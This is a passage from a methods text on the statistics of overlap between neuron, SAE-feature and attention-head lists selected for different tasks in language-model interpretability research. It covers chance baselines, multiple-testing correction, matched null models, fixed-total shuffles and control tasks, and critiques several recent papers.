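The factor C(n, k) counts the ways to choose the common units. The first term in the bracket counts the ways to fill the remaining places in the rankings, and the sum removes those in which all the rankings share another unit. Dividing by C(n, m)^i turns the count into a probability. For the top 100 of 768, Antverg and Belinkov calculated an expected overlap of 13.02 for two rankings and 1.69 for three, the same as 100²/768 and 100³/768². The short formula is enough for the average, but the longer one is useful for p-values because it gives the probability of every possible overlap. The R package that Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2015) describe in *Efficient Test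 and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections* also calculates exact probabilities for three or more sets.

Using one of their ranking methods, Antverg and Belinkov found that 70 of the top 100 units for grammatical number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. They also compared the top 100 units from three ranking methods for the same attribute. In all 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the three lists had more units in common than the 1.69 expected by chance. Three random lists share two or more units about half the time, so the evidence comes from the result holding in all 156 combinations rather than in any single one.

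### An early study of 43 languages

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, tested whether multilingual models store grammatical information in the same places for different languages. They used 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, including number, case and mood. For each category in each language, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the category from a word's representation. They then selected, one at a time, the 50 dimensions of the last layer that best supported the prediction, and counted how many each pair of languages shared. The paper uses "neurons" for these dimensions of the layer's output, not for the units in the MLP's larger hidden layer.

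On average, about 20% of the 50 dimensions overlapped, or ten per pair of languages. In m-BERT, with its 768 dimensions, two random sets share 50²/768 = 3.3. The probability of reaching a given overlap by chance falls quickly above that:

| Shared dimensions | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 | 0.00016 | 0.00003 |

For a single pair of languages, seven shared dimensions would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But there were 666 pairs for grammatical number alone, and if all the sets were random, about 24 of them would share seven or more dimensions. Stańczak and colleagues therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and only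 the pairs before that point count as significant. This keeps the probability of any false positives to at most 5%, even when the tests depend on each other, as they do here because each language's list appears in many pairs.

With 666 pairs, the strictest threshold is 0.05/666 = 0.000075, and a pair must share at least twelve dimensions to meet it. An average pair shares ten, which is too few to pass even though its overlap is three times the chance baseline. The thresholds loosen as more pairs pass, but eleven shared dimensions would be enough only after 355 pairs had passed. In m-BERT, about 266 pairs passed, so every significant pair shared at least twelve dimensions.

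Stańczak and colleagues reported the following proportions of significant pairs for m-BERT and two sizes of another multilingual model, XLM-R:

| | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large | Language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40% | 51% | 74% | 666 |
| Case | 10% | 18% | 17% | 300 |
| Mood | 0% | 7% | 5% | 105 |

With only 105 pairs, the strictest threshold for mood is eleven shared dimensions instead of twelve, so stricter testing does not explain the contrast between number and mood. The number of pairs matters more for other categories. Polarity, which distinguishes negated from affirmative forms, had three pairs, so eight shared dimensions could be enough to pass, and its 33% in m-BERT comes from a single pair.

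The size of the pool similarly affects comparisons between models. XLM-R-large has 1,024 dimensions, so two random sets of 50 share 2.4 on average, and ten shared dimensions meet the strictest threshold for grammatical number. XLM-R-base has 768 dimensions and needs twelve. Part of the rise in significant pairs from 51% to 74% may come from this lower requirement, especially as Stańczak and colleagues found that the larger model generally shared fewer dimensions between languages. The proportion of significant pairs measures how often an overlap was detectable, not how large it was.

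### A "low" overlap that matches chance

Short lists have such a low chance baseline that ignoring it often does no harm, but the baseline matters for long lists like those in *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026). *SelectInfer* aims to run language models on small devices by loading only the most useful neurons into memory. To find out how much those neurons depend on the task, Kabakibo and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B prompts for question answering, summarisation and translation. They selected the 40% of neurons with the highest absolute activation in each layer and averaged the overlap across layers.

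They first report that the lists for two tasks overlap by 68% to 72%, and the lists for all three by about 60%, and conclude that a stable core of neurons is active whatever the task. They then report an overlap between tasks of 24% to 26%, again for the top 40%, and conclude that each task also has its own specialised neurons. For comparison, they split each task's prompts into ten groups of ten and found that the groups' lists overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5%.

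Kabakibo and colleagues don't define overlap, so their figure of 24% to 26% could be below, at or above chance. If it is a Jaccard index, the expected value for two random lists, each containing 40% of a layer's neurons, is 0.4/1.6 = 25%, and the tasks overlap about as much as chance predicts. If it is the fraction of each list that is shared, the expected value is 40%. With 8,192 neurons per layer, 25% would be more than 22 standard deviations below that, a more striking result than the one they describe. They may also have divided the number of shared neurons by the number of all neurons in the layer. Chance would then be 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and 24% to 26% would mean that the tasks share 60% to 65% of each list.

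The 68% to 72% overlap and the 60% overlap for all three tasks are above chance on either of the usual definitions. Three random lists would have 16% of each list in common, or a Jaccard index of about 8%. The first conclusion, that many neurons are highly active on every task, is therefore secure, though unsurprising for a ranking by activation. But the two figures for overlap between tasks are hard to reconcile. Even if the lower figure is a Jaccard index and the higher one a shared fraction, converting the lower one to a shared fraction gives only 39% to 41%. The gap is smallest if the lower figure is a share of all neurons in the layer, but the higher figure must then use a different denominator, because two lists that each hold 40% of a layer can't share more than 40% of it.

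The method is still useful for its purpose. When Kabakibo and colleagues loaded the 70% of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B that their ranking favoured, an existing method for fast inference answered 11.6% of the questions in one benchmark correctly, compared with 0.26% when they loaded a random 70%. The ranking therefore finds useful neurons, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether different tasks need different ones.

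### Difference, ratio or corrected index

Three common measures combine an observed overlap with its baseline in a single number. The first, the difference from chance, is the shared fraction minus k/N. It is easy to read, but its maximum is 1 − k/N, so two identical lists that each hold 40% of the pool score only 60 percentage points.

The ratio to chance divides the number of shared units by k²/N, the overlap expected between two random lists of k units from a pool of N. Two identical lists give the maximum ratio, N/k. With k fixed, the ratio grows with the pool even if the overlap stays the same. It can't exceed 2.5 when each list holds 40% of the pool, but it can reach 1,000 when each holds a thousandth.

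*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) faces this problem because it compares models of very different sizes. It ranks attention heads by how strongly they respond to false statements, once when the model evaluates a claim and once when a user presses the model to agree with it. Pandey set k to about the square root of the number of heads, so that random lists share about one head in every model. The ratio to chance is then nearly equal to the number of shared heads, and its maximum is about the square root of the number of heads. Gemma 2 2B shares 13 of 15 heads, which is 12 times chance, while Llama 3.1 70B shares 57 of 72, which is 56 times chance. Llama's ratio is almost five times higher, although it shares a smaller fraction of its list (79% compared with 87%). Pandey notes this inflation and reports the shared fraction next to the ratio.

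The corrected index divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess:

corrected index = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (X − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

The corrected index is 1 for identical lists, 0 on average for random ones and negative for lists that overlap less than expected by chance. Kuncheva proposed it in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* for the related problem of whether a procedure for choosing a classifier's input variables picks the same ones when it runs again. In a toy example with ten variables, two runs agree on two of their top three. The overlap expected by chance is 0.9, so the corrected index is (2 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9) = 0.52. When Kuncheva compared random orderings with each other, their Jaccard index rose as the lists became longer, while the corrected index stayed near zero.

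The table below applies all three to results from this section and to two results from *Rewired or Gated?*, which studies attention heads before and after instruction tuning. The ratio's maximum is in brackets.

| | Shared | Pool | Expected | Difference (points) | Ratio | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stańczak and colleagues, average pair, 768 dimensions | 10 of 50 | 768 | 3.3 | 13.5 | 3.1 (15.4) | 0.14 |
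| Antverg and Belinkov, number in Spanish and French | 70 of 100 | 768 | 13.0 | 57.0 | 5.4 (7.7) | 0.66 |
| Pandey, Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 15 | 208 | 1.1 | 79.5 | 12.0 (13.9) | 0.86 |
| Pandey, Llama 3.1 70B | 57 of 72 | 5,120 | 1.0 | 77.8 | 56.3 (71.1) | 0.79 |
| *Rewired or Gated?*, Gemma 3 4B | 9 of 10 | 272 | 0.4 | 86.3 | 24.5 (27.2) | 0.90 |
| *Rewired or Gated?*, Llama 3.2 3B | 9 of 10 | 672 | 0.1 | 88.5 | 60.5 (67.2) | 0.90 |

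The models in the last two rows share the same number of heads, and only the ratio makes them look different. The ratio is safe for comparing results with the same k and N. For other comparisons, it should be reported with its maximum possible value.

For short lists the corrected index is almost the same as the plain shared fraction, so the correction matters mainly when the lists hold more than a few percent of the pool. If the 70% overlap in *SelectInfer* is a shared fraction, and 0.4 is the fraction expected by chance, the corrected index is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A shared fraction of 70% would result if 62.5% of each list were common to both tasks and the rest were random, because the random parts would overlap too. The corrected index is therefore not the size of the common core. Its value also depends on which measure is corrected. The same overlap has a Jaccard index of 0.54,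 with 0.25 expected by chance, which gives a corrected value of (0.54 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.38.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown examined 15 measures of agreement between selected sets in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (2018) and found that none had all five properties they considered essential. Kuncheva's index fails because it applies only to lists of equal length. If it is extended by using the shorter list's length as the maximum overlap, a list of 100 that lies entirely inside a list of 1,000 scores 1, the same as two identical lists. For unequal lists, it is better to report both lengths, the number shared and the expected number ab/N, from which a reader can calculate any of these measures.

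### What a tiny p-value establishes

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small p-value for a very small overlap. Cavus and colleagues searched 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B for those whose activity predicts that the model will give a false answer. They found ten with one set of trivia questions and four with a set of questions from web searches, and one neuron was on both lists. Random lists of these sizes would share an average of 10 × 4 / 348,160, or about 0.0001, neurons, so one shared neuron is roughly 8,700 times the number expected by chance. Cavus and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 and label the result "significant overlap". Two random lists would indeed be unlikely to share a neuron, but nine of the ten neurons on one list and three of the four on the other are not shared.

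*Rewired or Gated?* studies the heads that influence whether a model follows a false statement in its prompt or the fact it learned in training. Between seven and nine of the top ten heads stay the same after instruction tuning, an overlap that is both large and statistically significant. The published p-values, at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, are too small because they appear to give the probability of sharing more heads than observed, but a p-value should also include the observed number. The weakest result is seven shared heads out of ten in Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 576 heads. The probability of sharing eight or more by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability of sharing seven or more is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², about 500 times larger. Another table in the same study uses the correct definition. The mistake is easy to make because the upper-tail function in many statistics packages returns P(X > x), so the user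 has to enter x − 1 to get P(X ≥ x).

Even with the correct p-values, the two lists are clearly not independent draws in which every head has the same chance. But the test doesn't show which assumption failed, independence or equal chances. The lists may depend on each other because tuning preserved the mechanism that handles conflicting information. Or the heads may never have had equal chances. If only 14 heads ever reached the top ten, on any kind of prompt, two lists drawn at random from those 14 would share about seven heads on average. The p-value against all 576 heads would be just as small, even though the overlap would not be specific to conflicting information.

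*Rewired or Gated?* also reports that suppressing five of the selected heads made models follow the false statement 10 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed little on average. The selected heads therefore affect the behaviour both before and after tuning, though they may also matter for unrelated tasks.

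## Correcting for units that are selected for almost any task

A p-value calculated as if every unit were equally likely to be selected can be tiny even when the overlap is unremarkable. Cavus and colleagues also compared their list for trivia questions with one for biomedical questions. The lists, of ten and eight neurons, shared four, which gives a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. If only 30 neurons were realistic candidates, random lists of these lengths drawn from those 30 would share four or more 23% of the time.

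### Expected overlap when chances are unequal

Let aᵢ be the probability that unit i makes task A's list, and bᵢ the probability that it makes task B's list. One way to read these probabilities is to imagine drawing each task at random from a large collection, so that aᵢ is the share of tasks whose lists include unit i. If the two selections are independent, the unit is on both lists with probability aᵢbᵢ, and

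expected number shared = Σ aᵢbᵢ,

where the sum runs over all N units in the pool.

Suppose the probabilities are the same for both tasks and call them pᵢ. They add up to k, so their mean is k/N. The average of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance, which gives

Σ pᵢ² = N × (mean² + variance) = (k²/N)(1 + CV²).

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the pᵢ divided by their mean. If all units have the same chance, CV is zero and the formula gives the uniform baseline k²/N. A CV of 3 makes the expected overlap ten times the baseline.

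In a pool of 10,000 units, two uniform random lists of 100 share one unit on average. Suppose instead that 100 of the units are common ones, each with a probability of 0.5 of being on any task's list. They fill 50 places on an average list, and the other 9,900 units fill the remaining 50, with a probability of about 0.005 each. The common units contribute 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the expected overlap and the others contribute about 0.25, so two lists share about 25 units (the CV² of the selection probabilities is 24.25). That is a shared fraction of 25% and a Jaccard index of about 14%, although the two tasks are no more closely related than any other two. The uniform null model would give this overlap a p-value below 10⁻²⁸.

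When the selection probabilities differ between the two tasks, the expected overlap is (k²/N)(1 + r · CV_A · CV_B), where r is the correlation between aᵢ and bᵢ across units. Unequal probabilities therefore raise the expected overlap only if units that are more likely to be selected for one task also tend to be more likely to be selected for the other.

The gap between the two baselines widens with the number of tasks. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and compared their overlap with a uniform baseline, in which a given neuron makes all seven lists with probability 0.005⁷. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared across tasks. A neuron on one list has about a 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of being on the other six under the uniform baseline, compared with 53% if it makes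 each list with probability 0.9. A small group of such high-probability neurons can therefore produce an overlap trillions of times larger than the uniform baseline predicts.

### What makes a unit common

The firing rate matters most for SAE features, because a feature that doesn't fire on a task's prompts can't contribute to the task. A few features fire so often that they are candidates for every task's list. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. The ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

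A neuron's scale also affects its attribution score. The score multiplies a difference in activation by a gradient, so a neuron whose activations vary over a wide range tends to score high on many tasks. The gradient depends on the vector that the neuron adds to the MLP's output. If one neuron's output vector is twice as long as another's and points in the same direction, its gradient is twice as large on every task.

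Position in the network has a similar effect. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B for each of three unrelated tasks: refusing harmful requests, naming capital cities and making verbs agree with their subjects. For each task, 82% to 87% of the selected neurons were in the last three of the model's 16 layers. The pattern can differ when neurons are ranked by activation. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different school and university subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects overlapped strongly. In layers 15 and 25, mainly related subjects did, and in layer 35 the overlap rose again for all subjects.

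Some units respond to the format of the prompts. In the study by Li and Subramani, the questions about coloured objects have little to do with the school science questions, but both sets use multiple-choice answers. When the researchers selected attention heads and MLP blocks with RelP, the Jaccard index between these two tasks ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, compared with an average of about 0.38 over all pairs of tasks.

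Ordinary text helps to show how many of the selected units would be selected for almost any task. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons for each of mathematics problems, programming problems and Wikipedia text. The number on all three lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.085 for MLP neurons and 0.264 for units in the attention blocks. Uniform random lists would give about 0.00003. The MLP ratio means that roughly 12% to 22% of the neurons on each list were on all three, depending on how many were on exactly two. Those neurons can't be specific to mathematics or programming, since they are also in the top 1% for Wikipedia text.

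### How one direction can fill a ranking

In many language models, a few entries of the vector that passes between layers take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* how these massive activations distort rankings of SAE features. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, one direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of all variance in the activations.

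An SAE has to reproduce this direction to rebuild the activations accurately. It can do so with one feature that points along the direction, or with many features that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. The type of SAE that Delisle and Tan mainly studied keeps the 64 most active features on each token and does not favor either solution. Most of their SAEs used between 38 and 106 partly aligned features, about 1% of the features that ever fired. Removing any one of these features disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so they rank as highly important.

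Delisle and Tan compared GPT-2 SAEs from different training runs, not feature lists for different tasks. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. About 47 of the top 50 belonged to a group of 65 partly aligned features. Missing counterparts lower the measured overlap between runs, but within a single SAE the same group could inflate the overlap between tasks. If each task's list took 47 of its 50 features at random from these 65, two lists would share an average of 34 of them (47²/65), or 68% of each list, regardless of the tasks.

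How often the same units are selected for almost any task depends on the scoring method. Scores based on paired prompts avoid much of the problem if the massive activations don't differ between the prompts. Rankings by plain activation or by zero ablation lack this protection. Delisle and Tan used zero ablation, ranking features by setting each to zero on general text.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the top features control a specific behaviour. They chose five features from the top 50 and changed their activations to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. When they excluded features whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction was at least 0.01 before choosing, the success rates rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. The filter removed only 0.72% to 3.92% of the features that ever fired, and it needs no retraining.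 Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but less reliable. It reduced the direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%.

### Selection rules that favour features active everywhere

A selection rule can produce overlap even in a model without this peculiarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* looked for features that serve general operations such as copying. It used four tasks in which Gemma 2 2B must follow a pattern set by its prompt: repeating the word that followed a random sequence, giving the label for certain trigger words, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words.

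The study kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, with similar thresholds for groups of prompts. This rule excludes features that respond only to particular words, as intended, but it does not limit how often a feature may fire elsewhere, so a feature that is active on nearly all text passes for every task. In one type of SAE, the copying task had five features and the label task had nine, with a Jaccard index of 0.40, which corresponds to four shared features. Uniform random sets of the same sizes from the dictionary of about 65,000 features would share 0.0007 on average. However, four features that fire at the end of almost any prompt would produce the same overlap.

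The ablation results show that the selected features affect the tasks. Removing the nine features for the label task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing other sets of nine with similar firing rates and activation strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average. However, the nine already included every feature that met the selection thresholds, so each control feature must have failed at least one threshold, and the match in firing rate can only be approximate. The test also removed all nine features together, so it doesn't show whether the four shared ones have anything to do with following patterns.

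*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows how to check for features that are active everywhere. It looked for SAE features that were active on at least 80% of the examples in a cluster of similar text passages, then measured how often each was active in general. One feature was active on 93.3% of its cluster and 4.3% of the baseline examples, and another on 90% and 0.2%. Almost all of the 259 matched features had baseline rates below 5%. The same comparison would show whether the four features shared by the copying and label tasks are specific to such tasks.

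### Drawing random lists within layers or firing-rate bins

A matched null draws random lists that resemble the real ones in some property. The simplest version matches layers:

1. Count how many units each task selects from each layer.
2. Keep task A's list, and replace task B's units in each layer with the same number of random units from that layer.
3. Count the overlap, and repeat several thousand times.

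The expected overlap can also be calculated directly as Σ a_l b_l / N_l, where layer l has N_l units and the two tasks select a_l and b_l of them. For the lists of 200 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, the uniform baseline is 0.3 shared neurons. If 85% of each list is spread evenly over the last three layers, the expected overlap rises to 1.2, which is four times higher but still tiny. *Targeted Neuron Modulation* found that the lists for the same task before and after instruction tuning shared between 17 and 39 neurons in this model, so concentration in late layers explains little of that overlap. Layers can matter more when the units are larger or the lists are longer. Pandey tested the effect of layers for attention heads, and the overlap between lying and sycophancy remained significant in all eight models.

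Drawing random sets from the same layer doesn't correct for differences between units within that layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) studied networks that turn brain recordings into speech and drew 1,000 pairs of random neuron sets within each layer. The overlap between two source conditions was at or below chance in a convolutional layer, but about five to eight times chance in a recurrent layer. The comparison rules out layer size as the explanation, but the overlap in the recurrent layer could still come from a group of neurons that matter for any recording.

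To match firing rates, the researcher measures how often each unit fires, sorts the units into bins by rate, and follows the same three steps with bins in place of layers. The researcher can match both layer and firing rate by making separate bins for each layer.

The bins must be narrow where the common units are. In the earlier example with 10,000 units, suppose the 100 common units are also the 100 that fire most often. With ten equal bins, the top bin has 1,000 units, only 100 of which are common, and the expected overlap is 3.2. The expected overlap rises to 13 if the top bin holds 200 units, and to the correct 25 if it holds exactly the 100 common ones. Dividing units into tenths by firing rate would therefore seem to solve the problem but leave most of it in place. Bins on a logarithmic scale are usually better because firing rates are so uneven.

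### A firing-rate-matched null for SAE features

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used a firing-rate-matched null to compare features from different SAEs. The proposed SAE saves memory by giving each feature's output vector only d non-zero entries instead of 512. To test whether it learns the same features as a standard SAE, Mendoza-Smith calculated the Jaccard index between the sets of tokens on which the two SAEs' features fired. A feature counted as novel if its index with every feature of the standard SAE was below 0.1.

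Rare features tend to look novel under this definition because two unrelated sets that each contain 1% of tokens have an expected index of only about 0.005. Two unrelated features that each fire on a third of tokens have an expected index of 0.2, well above the threshold. To build the null, Mendoza-Smith therefore replaced each feature's set of tokens with 20 random sets of the same size.

| | Novel features | Novel under the matched null |
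|---|---|---|
| d = 7 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| d = 200 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The SAEs with d = 7 and d = 200 both share more features with the standard SAE than their firing rates predict. With d = 7, 15% of features had a match in the standard SAE, compared with 3% expected from firing rates alone. With d = 200, 40% had a match, compared with about zero expected. These figures measure overlap between the features of two SAEs, but the same reasoning applies to overlap between tasks.

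The matched null shows that random sets of tokens would look even more novel than the features of the SAE with d = 7, so that SAE's novelty of 0.85 does not by itself show that it learns unusual features. The paper's main text makes this mistake when it describes a novelty of 81% for d = 7 as above the matched null. Comparison with retraining better supports the intended conclusion. When Mendoza-Smith trained two standard SAEs from different random starting points, 68% of features were novel, so 0.85 indicates a larger difference than retraining produces. With d = 200, the difference is smaller than the one from retraining.

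### Matching units one by one

Nearest-neighbour matching avoids bins by pairing each unit with another that has nearly the same firing rate. A caliper is the largest difference the researcher allows within a pair. Zhang and Wang used this method to find out why dominant features, the quarter of features that supply the most activation, seem harder to interpret. They gave a language model a description of each feature and asked it to rank three examples by how strongly the feature fires. The model was less accurate for dominant features, but these also fire more often, so Zhang and Wang paired each one with the closest unused feature from the other three quarters, using percentile ranks of firing frequency within the SAE.

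| Caliper, in percentile points | Pairs retained | Remaining difference in firing frequency, in standard deviations | Accuracy of dominant features minus that of controls, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 |
| 20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 |
| 10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 |
| 5 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 |

A stricter caliper makes the groups more alike but discards more features. The strictest one almost eliminates the difference in firing frequency and drops 45% of the dominant features. The gap in accuracy persists at every setting, so firing frequency alone doesn't explain it. The gap's apparent growth is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap and each row covers a different selection of features.

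These losses are more serious for overlap between tasks, because the features without a close match are likely to be the most frequent ones, which are the most important to account for in the null model. A researcher who drops them from the baseline must also drop them from the observed overlap, and should report how many were lost. Percentile ranks can also hide large differences, since the top five percentile points may include both features that fire on 5% of tokens and features that fire on all of them.

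The random draw in an overlap null must be allowed to include the task's own units, whereas the matched control set in an ablation test should exclude them. Suppose each task selects 50 of the 100 common units and the two tasks share 40. A random draw of 50 from all 100 shares 25 with task A's list on average. If the draw must avoid task B's units, it can only take the other 50, of which 10 are on task A's list. The baseline falls from 25 to 10 because the real overlap is high, which makes that overlap look more surprising than it is.

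### Weighted sampling

If the researcher can estimate the probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ that unit i is selected for the first and second task, bins and pairs are unnecessary. The expected overlap is Σ aᵢbᵢ. If all selections are independent, the variance is Σ aᵢbᵢ(1 − aᵢbᵢ). In the example with 100 common units, this gives a standard deviation of 4.4 around the mean of 25, so 30 shared units would be unremarkable.

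Researchers can use the same probabilities to simulate lists by including each unit independently, which gives lists whose lengths vary around k. They can also draw exactly k units with weights, but common software routines then include the heaviest units less often than their weights imply. Researchers should count how often each unit appears in the simulated lists and adjust the weights if the frequencies don't match the intended probabilities.

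### Shuffling a table of tasks and units

Lists of selected units for many tasks can be arranged in a table with one row per task and one column per unit, with a 1 wherever a unit is on a task's list. Units selected for many tasks have high column totals. A fixed-total shuffle rearranges the 1s at random while keeping every row and column total, so each task keeps the length of its list and each unit stays on the same number of lists.

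The method comes from ecology, where the rows are species and the columns are islands or other sites. Two widespread species occur together on many islands even if neither affects the other. The manual of EcoSim, a program for such tests, traces the use of random tables with the original totals to Connor and Simberloff (1979). The standard way to generate them today is the Curveball algorithm, which Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014), in *The Babe Ruth Algorithm*, introduced. Applied to tasks, it works as follows:

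1. Pick two tasks at random and set aside the units that are on both lists.
2. Pool the units that are on exactly one of the two lists.
3. Deal the pooled units back at random, so that each task receives as many as it contributed.
4. Repeat with other pairs until the table is thoroughly mixed.

Each trade leaves the overlap between the two trading tasks unchanged, but it changes their overlap with every other task. *A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks* (Carstens, Berger and Strona, 2018) confirms that the procedure samples all possible tables with equal probability, and provides code in Python and R. The procedure is fast enough for neurons, since Strona and colleagues could randomise tables with more than 100 million cells, and a table of 50 tasks by a million neurons has 50 million.

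As an example of practical settings, *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) used four independent chains of trades to shuffle a table of publications and the works they cite. It discarded the first 50 sweeps of each chain, then saved every tenth table until it had 10,000 per chain. It allowed trades only between publications from the same year. For neurons, shuffling each layer's table separately would similarly preserve how many units each task selects from each layer.

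Suppose tasks A and B both select units 1, 2 and 3, and tasks C and D both select units 1, 4 and 5. Unit 1 is on all four lists, so it stays there in every shuffle and adds one shared unit to every pair. The other four units can be arranged in 90 ways that keep the number of units per task and the number of tasks per unit fixed. Across these arrangements, A and B share 1.67 units on average. They have identical lists in six of the 90, so the p-value for sharing all three units is 6/90, or about 0.07.

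The average overlap across all pairs of tasks is also 1.67, both before and after shuffling. A unit on m lists is shared by m(m − 1)/2 pairs of tasks, so a shuffle that fixes m for every unit also fixes the total number of shared units across all pairs. A fixed-total shuffle can therefore show that some pairs share more units than others, but not that tasks in general share many units. With only two tasks, the shuffle can't change the overlap.

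The test is strict even for single pairs. EcoSim's manual notes that it rarely produces false positives, while *Ecological network analysis reveals cancer-dependent chaperone-client interaction structure and robustness* warns that it makes real effects harder to detect. Ulrich and Gotelli (2012) proposed a looser alternative, in which row and column totals vary from table to table but match the original totals on average. This alternative resembles weighted sampling and also lets the average overlap vary.

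### Does matching remove real sharing?

One objection to all these corrections is that some units may be selected for many tasks because those tasks need them. For example, arithmetic, translation and logic might all rely on neurons that retrieve words from earlier in the prompt. Such neurons would fire often and be selected for many tasks. A null model that matches firing rates would count their contribution to the overlap as background, although these are the neurons that a researcher studying shared mechanisms hopes to find.

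The objection is correct if the question is whether tasks A and B share units. Comparing the observed overlap with the uniform baseline answers that question, and the answer is yes if both tasks depend on the common units. A separate question is whether A and B share more units than the general use of those units predicts, which only a matched null can answer. Suppose the two tasks in the example with 10,000 units share 40. Uniform chance accounts for 1, the general use of the common units accounts for another 24, and the remaining 15 are specific to the pair. That excess is about 3.4 standard deviations under weighted sampling. Reporting all three numbers lets readers answer both questions.

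If the claim is that all tasks draw on a common core, the 24 are the relevant evidence, and subtracting them would assume that the claim is false. The 15 are relevant to the claim that arithmetic and logic share a reasoning mechanism that translation lacks. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) points out that even the null model that preserves the most information about the data is a statistical hypothesis, not the ground truth.

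Overlap can't show whether the common units are shared machinery. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models. This suggests that those features rank so high largely because of how the SAE divides up the activations, rather than because the model uses each of them for something important. But removing the features that recurred in copying and labelling tasks did far more damage than removing features with roughly similar firing rates, which is some evidence that the model does use them. To tell the cases apart, a researcher can ablate only the common units and measure the effect on each task and on ordinary text.

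### Estimating how common a unit is

The selection probabilities for a matched null should not be estimated from the two tasks being compared. Suppose the two tasks' lists have 100 units each and share 40. If a researcher estimates each unit's probability as the fraction of these two lists that include it, the 40 shared units get 1 and the other 120 get 0.5. The expected overlap is then 40 × 1² + 120 × 0.5² = 70, which is above the observed 40. In general, for two lists of k units with X in common, this baseline is (k + X)/2. Because X is at most k, the observed overlap can never exceed the baseline.

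Estimating pᵢ from other tasks avoids the circularity, but with few tasks the expected overlap still comes out too high. If unit i is on mᵢ of T other lists, the obvious estimate of pᵢ² is (mᵢ/T)², which is too high on average because mᵢ varies randomly. In the example with an expected overlap of 25, using ten other tasks would give about 33 on average. Using mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)/(T(T − 1)) instead corrects this. Summed over all units, it equals the average number of units shared by a pair of the other tasks.

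Neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles, provides far more data and is unlikely to contain much of either task. It works well for finding features that fire everywhere, but a firing rate is only a proxy for the probability of selection. Neutral text also misses units that respond to the task format. For example, a neuron that handles the letters of multiple-choice answers may hardly ever fire on an encyclopedia article, yet be selected for every multiple-choice task. Researchers can find such neurons by using other tasks with the same format. The content of those tasks should be as unrelated as possible to the tasks being compared, because if they require the ability in question, the matched null will count the sharing that the researcher wants to detect as expected overlap.

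## Measuring a floor and a ceiling with control tasks

A matched null corrects only for properties that the researcher has thought of and measured, such as layer or firing rate. A control task goes through the same pipeline as the real tasks, from prompts to scores to selected units, so anything in the pipeline that inflates overlap should affect it too, even if the researcher hasn't thought of it. In an earlier example, a sorting routine filled two lists with the same 40 zero-scored features, which gave tasks with nothing in common a Jaccard index of 25%. No formula for random draws would have predicted that, but an unrelated third task would have had about the same index with each of them.

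Control tasks supply the floor, and a task's overlap with itself supplies the ceiling.

### Control tasks for probes

Control tasks come from research on probes, the small classifiers described earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that the model encodes parts of speech or only that the probe has learned the task. For their control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise them.

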